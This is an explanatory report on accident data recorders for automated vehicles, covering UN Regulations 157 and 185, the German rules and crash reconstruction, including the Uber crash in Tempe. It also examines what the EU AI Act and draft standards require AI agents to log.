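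Section 1g is clearer than section 63a about who is responsible. The keeper must store the data, and the manufacturer must equip the vehicle so that the keeper can do so. This suits a transport company with a fleet of buses and a technical department better than a private owner. But even a transport company depends on the manufacturer's software to detect near-accidents. If the software misses one, the keeper may breach a legal duty without knowing it.

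### Regulation 185: a record of what the system did

On 24 June 2026, UN delegates adopted UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation (GTR 26), which cover automated driving systems in general. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 treaty, and GTR 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Regulation 157 was limited to lane keeping, whereas Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 185 applies to driverless vehicles and to those with a person on standby.

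By then the recorder's purpose had grown beyond establishing who was driving. In 2022 GRVA agreed that the recorder should mainly monitor the safety of automated driving and identify when the system was in control. Delegates accepted that others might use the data to settle liability, but this was not the primary goal, GlobalAutoRegs reports. To judge whether a system drives safely, a regulator needs to know how it responded to surrounding traffic, which a list of handovers does not show.

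The recorder for the new rules therefore keeps the short entries and, when a trigger occurs, also saves a time series, a run of readings at regular intervals. Chen and Hynd's examples of triggers are a collision and a fallback that the system starts itself. For the British contribution to the negotiations, their team asked collision investigators to sort the available data into "must haves" and "nice to haves". The team then used invented incidents to check whether each selected item was needed to reconstruct what had happened.

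Images are the largest addition. In April 2026 the negotiators corrected the draft to make them mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft global technical regulation uses the same interval. The car therefore has to constantly keep the latest images in temporary memory, as an EDR does with speed readings.

This greatly changes the size of the record. If one camera takes ten images a second at 200 kilobytes each, a single trigger produces roughly 28 megabytes, or 140 images. All 2,500 timestamps from the footnote in Regulation 157 would fit into 50 kilobytes at twenty bytes an entry.

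Images show what was in front of the camera, but they do not prove that the system recognised it. If a cyclist is visible in the images and the car did not brake, the software may have missed the cyclist, or it may have detected the cyclist and predicted the wrong path. A list of the objects the system had detected would help distinguish these errors. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a joint proposal on such "detected objects" that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom submitted in February 2026.

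### The dispute over triggers

A recorder triggered only by collisions doesn't capture near misses, from which a regulator could learn about a dangerous system before it hurts anyone. In autumn 2025 the European Commission proposed an additional trigger based on time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. A car that is 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. With a threshold of 2.5 seconds, the recorder would save the data even if the car then braked and avoided the lorry. Such a trigger would also give "near-accident" in section 1g a measurable meaning.

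CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, and OICA, the worldwide association of carmakers, submitted a joint position on the idea on 31 October 2025. The Commission then proposed a definition, and both papers went to a meeting on 6 November, according to the record at GlobalAutoRegs. By 2 December, the standards body SAE had suggested thresholds and the Commission had submitted two more versions, one of them for a "Euclidean and predicted" time to collision, according to the list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Judging by the number of versions, a near miss is hard to define precisely enough for software, even with a simple formula to start from.

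The main difficulty is setting the threshold. If it is too low, the recorder misses dangerous situations, and if it is too high, ordinary driving in dense traffic sets it off. Research that the Commission presented in October 2026 applied several measures of danger to SHRP2, an American collection of everyday driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to figures reported by GlobalAutoRegs, time to collision would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 83 times in 100, and distance to the vehicle ahead would do so about 88 times. The Commission was looking for safety indicators and did not test a recorder. But a car spends almost all its time in normal driving, so even a small rate of false alarms could produce far more recordings than real near misses do.

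Industry raised a similar objection about lorries and buses. The existing EDR rules for heavy vehicles include sudden deceleration as a trigger. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), CLEPA and OICA argue that this trigger is too sensitive for a recorder that has to keep detailed data for several months. They prefer a detected collision, supplemented by the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

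Suppliers also object to the overall amount of data. In *Shaping the standard*, the suppliers' association CLEPA welcomes the new rules but questions whether the recording requirements are proportionate. It warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle design and cause compliance bottlenecks. CLEPA gives no figures, and its members would bear some of the cost. Its complaint is more persuasive for triggers that fire often than for images of collisions, which are rare. Fourteen seconds of crash images is a modest amount of data for a car that processes camera images continuously.

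### When the new rules take effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that this would take "roughly one month", but the treaty notice gives six. Enough objections to block it are unlikely, since 13 of the 62 members would have to object. More than half of the members took part in the June vote and agreed unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

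The global technical regulation has no comparable date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in that agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must give written reasons if it cannot. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new guidance for automated vehicles. The guidance will be voluntary and may cover data recording.

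Negotiators have already planned changes to the recorder. A second phase of work is to produce proposed amendments by October 2027 and final ones by October 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Negotiators have yet to settle what to record after a vehicle stops itself or leaves the area where its system may operate. Japan has also asked to discuss systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to the driving decision, because investigators may struggle to identify the cause of an accident.

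Between 2021 and 2026, the main question for the recorder moved from who was driving to what the system perceived and did:

| Stage | Events | Data | Trigger | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (2021): who was driving? | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergency and minimal-risk manoeuvres, collisions, failures | Type of event, reason, date and time; software version | Each event adds an entry | Manufacturer |
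| Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act (2021): what did the vehicle do, and did anyone intervene? | Interventions by the supervisor, conflict scenarios, unplanned lane changes or swerves, operating faults | Thirteen categories, including position, speed, weather and outside commands | Any of the four occasions | Keeper; the manufacturer must make storage possible |
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 (2026): what did the system perceive and do? | Changes of control, fallbacks, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, severe failures | Timed entries, plus time series and images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a trigger | Each event adds an entry; a trigger such as a collision saves the fuller record | Manufacturer |

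## How are the records used to reconstruct a crash?

After a serious crash, a court, prosecutor or insurer may ask a reconstruction expert to work out what happened. No single source covers everything, so the expert combines the recorders' data with videos, marks on the road and damage to build one timeline.

### From the roadside to a timeline

The first task is to preserve the evidence. Nobody should drive the car, because new journeys can overwrite the entries in the driving-mode recorder. A later event may also overwrite the EDR's data if the collision was too mild to fire an airbag or belt tensioner. The police or the expert should also measure the scene, ideally before anyone moves the vehicles. Böhm and colleagues describe a hypothetical fatal collision with a cyclist in which people move the vehicles because of the traffic. A reconstruction from the physical traces is then so imprecise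 that the driver appears to have been able to avoid the crash, although nobody could have.

The expert then reads the recorders. The EDR is usually part of the airbag control unit, and US rules require it to be readable with a commercially available tool, without the manufacturer's help. The driving-mode entries are available through the diagnostic socket. Many manufacturers also store additional data, but outsiders can rarely tell how much is stored or what triggers the recording, according to Böhm and colleagues.

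The expert next aligns the clocks. An EDR that follows the UN rules stores no date or time and only counts back from its trigger. The driving-mode recorder uses universal time, and a dashboard camera's clock may never have been set. The expert therefore needs a moment that appears in every source, usually the impact. The driving-mode recorder's entry for the EDR trigger links those two records, and the first video frame that shows contact links the camera to both.

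Experts can check the electronic data against physical traces, estimating speed from the damage, the vehicles' final positions and the distance a rider was thrown. If these estimates disagree with the EDR, the expert has to find out why. One possible reason is hard braking. Böhm and colleagues note that the speed stored in an EDR can differ by 10 per cent from the car's true speed when the anti-lock brakes are working at full force. Video can also help, because an expert with an exact 3D survey of the scene can measure distances and speeds in the images.

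Finally, the expert tests each party's account against the timeline. If a driver says the system was in control until the impact, the record should contain no handover before then. The expert can also calculate whether the crash would still have happened if someone had reacted differently.

### The lorry crash, second by second

The invented lorry crash from the earlier sections can show how this works. Suppose that the lorry was standing at the end of a traffic jam and that the car's EDR stored steering as well as speed and braking. The combined timeline might look like this:

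| Seconds before impact | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The system issues a takeover request | Driving-mode recorder |
| 3.5 to 3 | The driver turns the steering wheel | EDR |
| 3 | The system goes off because the driver overrode the steering | Driving-mode recorder |
| 1.5 to 1 | The driver presses the brake pedal | EDR |
| 0 | The car hits the lorry | Both |

The EDR takes two readings a second, so it can place the steering and braking only to within half a second.

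The driver says the system was in control and gave no warning. The driving-mode record contradicts both claims. It shows who was driving and whether the system had asked the driver to take over, which are the legal questions.

Investigators also need the EDR to work out whether the driver could still have prevented the crash after taking over. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres a second. If it kept that speed for two seconds after the handover and then braked at 8 m/s² for one second, it was about 88 metres from the lorry when the driver took over. A driver who needs half a second to move a foot to the brake covers 15 metres, and the car then needs another 58 metres to stop. The car would have stopped 14 metres short of the lorry, so the driver could have avoided the crash by braking immediately.

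If the handover came only two seconds before the impact, the car was then about 57 metres from the lorry. Even with the same prompt braking, it would have hit the lorry at almost 60 km/h. An error of one second is the difference between a crash the driver could have prevented and one the driver could only have made less severe.

The driving-mode recorder alone cannot rule out such an error. Its entries put the takeover at 08:02:37 and the EDR trigger at 08:02:40. If the clock was ahead or behind by a constant amount, the error cancels when the expert subtracts one time from the other. But the recorder stores only whole seconds. If it drops the fractions, the takeover could have happened at any time from 08:02:37 until just before 08:02:38, and the impact at any time from 08:02:40 until just before 08:02:41. The true interval could therefore be anywhere from just over two seconds to just under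 four.

Here, the EDR solves the problem because it shows the driver turning the wheel at least three seconds before the impact. If the driver had used the off switch instead, the EDR might contain no record of the handover, and then the expert could not say whether braking would have prevented the crash.

Neither recorder can establish whether the driver was watching the road or whether six seconds was too long to respond. They also do not show whether the system had detected the lorry when it issued the takeover request, or why it did not slow down in the six seconds before the driver took over. A product liability claim against the manufacturer could depend on those answers, and an expert would need to know what the system perceived and planned to provide them.

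### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigators had that kind of data after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a self-driving system still under development. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

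The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash largely from the system's own log. The log gave this sequence, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
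|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and unknown object | Changes between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
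| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; the system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the system sounds a warning and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough, but it kept losing track of her movement. To predict an object's path, the software combined its previous positions with a typical goal for its type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software ignored an object's previous positions whenever its classification changed. It also gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was walking steadily towards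 the car's lane, but the system treated her as a new object with no history each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software was also designed to delay braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden onset of braking. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no signal that it had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

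The car slowed from almost 45 mph to 39 mph in the last four seconds. The log shows that it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route. An investigator who had only the car's speed could easily have mistaken this for a reaction to the pedestrian.

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her bag before the drive and was attending to the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Records from streaming services show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including from six seconds to about one second before the impact. The phone was out of the camera's view, and the streaming records cannot show whether anyone was watching. But the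 three sources together make her version of events very unlikely.

The investigators also had to establish whether an attentive operator could have seen the pedestrian. She becomes visible in the dashboard camera's video only about two seconds before the impact, but when investigators visited the site at the same time of night, they could see much better than the video suggested. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. This distance is probably generous, because the officer was driving slowly in a test of how far away a pedestrian was visible. But on the night of the crash, the system first detected the pedestrian at only 350 feet (107 metres), and the operator had a clear line of sight from then on. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time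 to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The Volvo's control modules provided a partial check on Uber's data. They had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their data on the car's movement matched Uber's log. They could not confirm the changing classifications, and for those the investigators relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied. Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the group responsible for the technical report.

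Uber and Volvo both simulated how the crash might have gone with different software. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Each company had an interest in a favourable result, but Volvo's result has some outside support. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

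The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and too little protection against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. Uber's cameras could have revealed phone use, but the company rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed this operator's before the crash. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

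A basic driving-mode record could have supported few of these findings. It would have shown that the system was on for the last 19 minutes, issued no takeover request during that time and switched off when the operator turned the wheel. With times in whole seconds, it could not have shown whether the operator took over 0.02 seconds before the impact or most of a second earlier. The findings on the detections, the delayed braking, the phone and Uber's supervision depended on other evidence.

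The record could even have led to the wrong conclusion about the operator. German law allows the driver of an automated car to look away if the car has not requested a takeover and there is no obvious reason to take over. The Tempe operator's job, however, was to watch the road the whole time. A court judging a person's conduct needs to know that person's duties as well as who was driving.

### Systems that switch off just before impact

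The Tempe car travelled only about 35 centimetres between the operator's turn of the wheel and the impact, but the operator was technically in control when it hit. A statistician who counted only crashes in which the system was still on would have classified this one as human-driven.

An automated driving system can switch off just before a crash without anyone trying to hide its role. A driver who sees a collision coming will often brake or grab the wheel, and in many cars either action switches the system off. The system may also return control to the driver when it reaches a situation it cannot handle. If these crashes were not counted as involving automation, automation would look safer than it is.

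The US regulator NHTSA requires manufacturers and operating companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The current version of this rule, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers level 2 assistance as well as automated systems from level 3 upwards. Companies must also count an attempt to engage the system during those 30 seconds, even if the system rejected it. This includes, for example, a driver who presses the button and wrongly believes that the car has taken over.

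A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved a car with a level 3 or higher system.

For these higher-level systems, the company must also report less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. These include crashes with expected damage of more than $1,000, and crashes with less expected damage if the car hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved. The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, and fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

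The previous version used the same 30-second period but required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which seeks approval to continue the reporting for another three years, explains why the agency extended the deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, but the agency often did not follow up for several days.

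In thirty seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels more than 900 metres, and a driver who took over at the start of that period may well have caused the crash alone. Such a long period suits the rule's purpose, which is to find crashes that NHTSA may need to investigate for safety defects, but the rule does not decide who was at fault. The lorry crash would be reportable in the United States if, for example, an airbag deployed, even though the driver had been in control for three seconds. An expert would still have to work out whether three seconds was enough time for the driver to avoid the crash.

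The statistics also depend on companies describing their systems correctly. According to NHTSA, companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes classified level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the other way round. The agency is working with them to correct the data.

### Are the recorders enough?

Few crashes leave a log as detailed as the one from Tempe. In crash tests at Allianz's technical centre, Kreutner and colleagues found that EDR data from several manufacturers' cars agreed well with measurements from laboratory equipment, though they give no figures for the differences. EDR data from real crashes were harder to use because the speed before the collision was sometimes ambiguous, and data that could help decide who was liable, such as indicator status, were often missing.

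A bigger problem is that many crashes never trigger the EDR. Kreutner and colleagues report that an airbag fires in fewer than 3 per cent of the claims that insurers settle. An EDR probably contains useful data more often than that, because a sharp change of speed can trigger it even when no airbag fires. But they also found that even fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists on urban roads rarely reach the US trigger threshold. In Germany in 2016, accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists made up 27.8 per cent of fatal road accidents and 33.2 per cent of those with serious injuries.

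Böhm and colleagues describe a real collision between a car and a motorcycle at a junction in a 30 km/h zone. There were no marks on the road from before the impact and no EDR that an independent expert could read. The distance the motorcyclist was thrown suggested speeding, but Böhm and colleagues say such estimates can be off by up to 10 km/h either way. A rider whose speed was estimated at 40 km/h could therefore have been within the limit or 20 km/h above it.

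The car had also sent video from its cameras to the manufacturer, and investigators secured it with a prosecutor's order. The video showed that the motorcyclist was speeding. It also showed that a passing VW Touran had blocked the car driver's view, and even a working EDR could not have shown the Touran.

This is one case, chosen to show the value of video, so it isn't evidence of how often the recorders fail. More broadly, the researchers look for types of accident that physical traces and a US-style EDR cannot explain, identify the missing data, and then check their proposals against real accidents and staged crashes. This method is good for finding gaps, but it cannot show how common they are. Böhm's group and Allianz both belong to AHEAD, a working group that campaigns for a more comprehensive recorder.

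*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report for the British government, finds that recorders triggered by a crash rarely raise false alarms but miss many minor incidents. In rare cases, a very severe crash can destroy the recorder or the sensor that triggers it. Chapman therefore advises that liability rules include a fallback for when data are missing.

German courts have had little chance to use the driving-mode record, because so few cars have to keep one. Böhm and colleagues reported in 2020 that the courts were increasingly asking manufacturers for the other data that modern cars store. The researchers expect a manufacturer to hand over these data readily when they show that its system worked properly, but doubt that it would release everything if the data revealed a malfunction. No standard specifies what these additional records must contain, so the manufacturer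 could say that the car had never stored the missing data.

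## What logs of AI agents exist today, and what does the law require?

Companies that build or use AI agents mostly decide for themselves what to log, much as carmakers decide which extra data their cars store. The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to log events automatically, but not before December 2027, and the requirement won't cover most everyday agents.

### What agents record now

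An investigator who asks for an AI agent's log today will probably receive a record designed for another purpose. Developers log an agent's steps to find bugs, and companies that sell access to models log usage to bill for it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that frameworks for building agents already logged certain actions. A 2026 conference paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, says that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors.

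One common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. The format represents a task as a trace, made up of timed steps called spans. Each model call or tool call is a span, linked to the larger step it belongs to. The project's conventions for generative AI standardise field names, so one company's software can read traces from another company's agent. The recommended default in the 2025 versions is to leave out the text of instructions, outputs and tool results, because it can be sensitive and very long, but developers can choose to record it.

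That default suits debugging better than investigation. For the invented Leipzig task, in which an agent cancelled the wrong hotel booking, the available records might differ like this:

| Record | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Billing record | Three model calls, the amount of text in each, the price | Everything the agent did |
| Trace without text | Three model calls and two tool calls, their duration, the model's name | The booking numbers and the refund terms |
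| Full activity log | All eight entries, with their text | Whether the clerk knew that the refund terms differed |

The trace without text would show no errors, because neither tool call failed. A developer looking for bugs can also keep records of a small sample of tasks and delete the rest after a few days, since a common bug will soon recur, but an investigator needs the record of the specific task that went wrong.

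The company that runs the model may have no copy. Chan and colleagues found that some model providers offered business customers a service without logging because those customers worried about trade secrets. Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Under such a contract, the firm in the Leipzig case would have to rely on whatever its own software had saved. The booking site might also have a record, but only of the requests it received. The firm could use that record to confirm which booking the agent cancelled, but not why.

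Ordinary logs are also easy to alter. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that standard application logging easily captures an agent's tool calls and model responses, but it is hard to prove that nobody has changed those records if a regulator asks six months later.

Even a complete and unaltered log of the software may not show how people directed and oversaw it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than a single bad output. Suppose the Leipzig agent had asked the clerk to approve the cancellation, and the approval window showed only a booking number. The clerk would have had no way to spot the mistake, yet a log entry reading "approved" would seem to shift the blame to the clerk. An investigator would also need a record of what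 was on the screen.

### The 2024 proposal for activity logs

Chan and colleagues described activity logs as one of three ways to give outsiders more "visibility", meaning insight into where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The other two were agent identifiers, which show other parties that they are dealing with an agent and possibly which one, and real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's behaviour as it happens and can block it.

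A monitor can only catch problems it can detect as they happen, such as a payment above a set limit. Logs let investigators find causes that nobody had thought to look for. Identifiers make the logs easier to use, because a bank that receives a suspicious transfer could trace it to a particular agent and ask the company running that agent to investigate.

The paper presented these measures as options and did not call for governments to impose them immediately. It suggested matching the level of detail to the risk, so that an agent trading on financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader does. It also pointed out that when someone downloads a model and runs an agent on their own computer, no outside company sees the inputs and outputs, a gap that any logging duty will have trouble closing. Chan and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could help oversee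 very large deployments of this kind, but a single agent on a home computer would go unnoticed.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act

The AI Act divides the work of logging between providers and deployers. A provider, roughly what the earlier sections call the developer, develops an AI system or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, but people who use AI privately do not count as deployers.

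Article 12 is a rule about design. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". It must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
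- helping the provider to monitor the system after it has gone on sale;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

These purposes do not include settling who should pay for damage. Article 12 is mainly about whether the product is safe. In this respect it resembles UN Regulation 185, the 2026 rules for automated driving, more than Germany's section 63a. A log that meets Article 12's requirements may also help in a lawsuit.

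The Act leaves it to the provider to work out which events are relevant, with one exception. Systems for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, must at least log:

- when each use began and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- who checked the result.

This short list is the part of the Act closest to section 63a. It is easy to write because such a system does one thing repeatedly. An agent that searches the web in one step and sends an email in the next would need a much longer list.

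Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (copy on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Other laws, particularly data protection law, may set a different period. Article 26(6) applies the same rule to deployers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*).

Section 63a requires data to be deleted after six months. The AI Act instead requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and they may keep them longer if data protection law permits. The Act's two storage rules do not set a longer period for cases in which something has gone wrong, as section 63a does.

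Both articles apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Suppose a start-up sells an agent that screens job applications, and the agent runs on the employer's servers and calls a language model from a third company. The employer controls the agent's log and must keep it. The start-up may control no logs, in which case it has none to keep. The model company may have a record of every input and output, but these two articles do not require it to save anything because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening system. It is therefore important that the start-up designs the agent to store complete logs on the employer's side. According to Help Net Security, Article 13 also requires the start-up to document how the employer can collect and interpret the logs.

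### Which agents count as high-risk

The duties depend on what a system is for, and a system is not high-risk just because it is an agent. A system can qualify as high-risk either through product safety, for example if the AI is a safety component of a machine or a medical device (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), or through Annex III, a list of sensitive areas. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

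An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers can therefore be high-risk, while one that books hotels, writes software or sorts email normally is not. The Leipzig agent would have no duty to log under the Act, and neither would an office assistant like the one in the EchoLeak case, in normal use. A coding agent that deletes a company's customer records could do far more damage than a poor ranking of two applicants, but it would not have to keep logs under the Act either. The Act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules.

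General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a manager asks an ordinary office agent to rank fifty job applications, the agent is doing high-risk work that its developer may never have intended. According to a note in CEN's draft European standard *AI trustworthiness framework*, a deployer can count as the provider in certain circumstances. The manager's firm might then have to meet duties designed for a manufacturer, even though its agent may lack the necessary logging functions.

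Providers can also conclude that their system is not high-risk even though it operates in a listed area. The European Commission proposed to stop requiring these providers to register their systems in an EU database, but the final amendment kept a lighter form of the requirement, according to Freshfields. Regulators can therefore at least see which providers have reached this conclusion. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on the classification at about the same time as the amendment, in July 2026.

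### Why the duties start later than planned

The logging duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), moved that date to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

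The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, and the European Parliament's research service lists the rest as still in development. Anyone who investigates an incident with a hiring agent before December 2027 will therefore find only the logs that companies chose to keep or had to keep under other laws.

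The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already includes a commitment on reporting serious incidents involving the most powerful models. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), the Code acknowledges that information about an incident cannot be reconstructed only in retrospect. This supports recording in advance, but the commitment applies to companies that develop the models, not to the many firms that build agents with them.

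### Two draft standards on logging

Because Article 12 is so general, companies will look to technical standards for the details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised by citing it in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the law.

Two draft standards cover how to log AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached the final-draft stage and that the European one had gone out for comment. The European standard is due for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

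The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can now skip the final vote on a delayed AI standard if the comment stage produces a positive result, and deal with the comments in the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they do this for the logging standard, companies will get it sooner, but any faults that reviewers find may stay in the first version.

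The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. But an injured person or an insurer usually wants to know whose mistake caused the harm. An agent can pass both checks and still reject the best applicant because of a misread date.

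The draft also defines harm narrowly, as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. The €310 lost in the Leipzig case would not qualify, even if the agent were high-risk. This definition follows the Act's focus on health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means a provider could follow the standard and still lack the records needed for a dispute about money.

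Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability is appropriate and then answers set questions about the possible hazards. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, for example, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could be much longer than six months, because a rejected applicant may not learn for a year that an agent made the decision.

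The international draft takes a similar approach. According to the version in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, which went out for a vote in November 2025, the provider must choose the events to log according to risk. It groups the triggers for logging into three kinds:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of bias, an attack, inputs the system was not built for, or model drift, which is a gradual decline in how well a model fits its data.
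- **Human oversight:** interventions and audits by people.

These categories fit a system that receives a request and returns an answer. In the Leipzig case, they would cover the clerk's instruction and the final message, but they may not cover the steps in between. The tool calls and the refund terms would appear in communication between the system and its components and in its use of external data, which the draft mentions only as sources that a log "can include".

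The European draft's examples of events, which include temperature readings, processor load and changes in data quality, have even less to do with agents. But its definition of an event includes a detail that would be useful for agents: an event can be an expected change that does not happen. If an agent normally asks for approval before it cancels a booking and one day does not, the missing request could count as an event if somebody had specified it in advance.

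### Events, format and testing

For agents not used for biometric identification, neither Article 12 nor the two storage articles list events the way UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping lists sixteen. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, criticise the three articles for prescribing no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation between agents. Two companies selling similar hiring agents could therefore log different things and both believe they comply.

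There are good reasons to leave the list open. According to the introduction to the international draft, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and the relevance of events can change later. A lane keeping system has only a few possible actions, while an agent can gain new ones whenever somebody connects another tool. Pustozerova and colleagues also expect some companies to log more than the law requires, for their own security. But an open list could still include a few compulsory events. The international draft already defines "transfer of control" as a change in who or what controls a system, which is close to the handover that section 63a requires cars to record.

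The AI Act prescribes no log format either, so investigators cannot count on anything like a car's standard diagnostic socket. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrical engineering association, describes the international draft as deliberately setting no fixed structure for the data. An annex to the draft gives one structure as an example.

This matters most when several agents from different companies work on one task, because an investigator has to merge their logs into one timeline. Regulation 157 limits clock errors to one second, but the international draft calls only for accuracy appropriate to the type of event and an explanation of that accuracy in the technical documentation. If one company's clock runs two seconds behind another's, an agent's reply may appear to come before the request that prompted it, even if both companies documented their clocks correctly.

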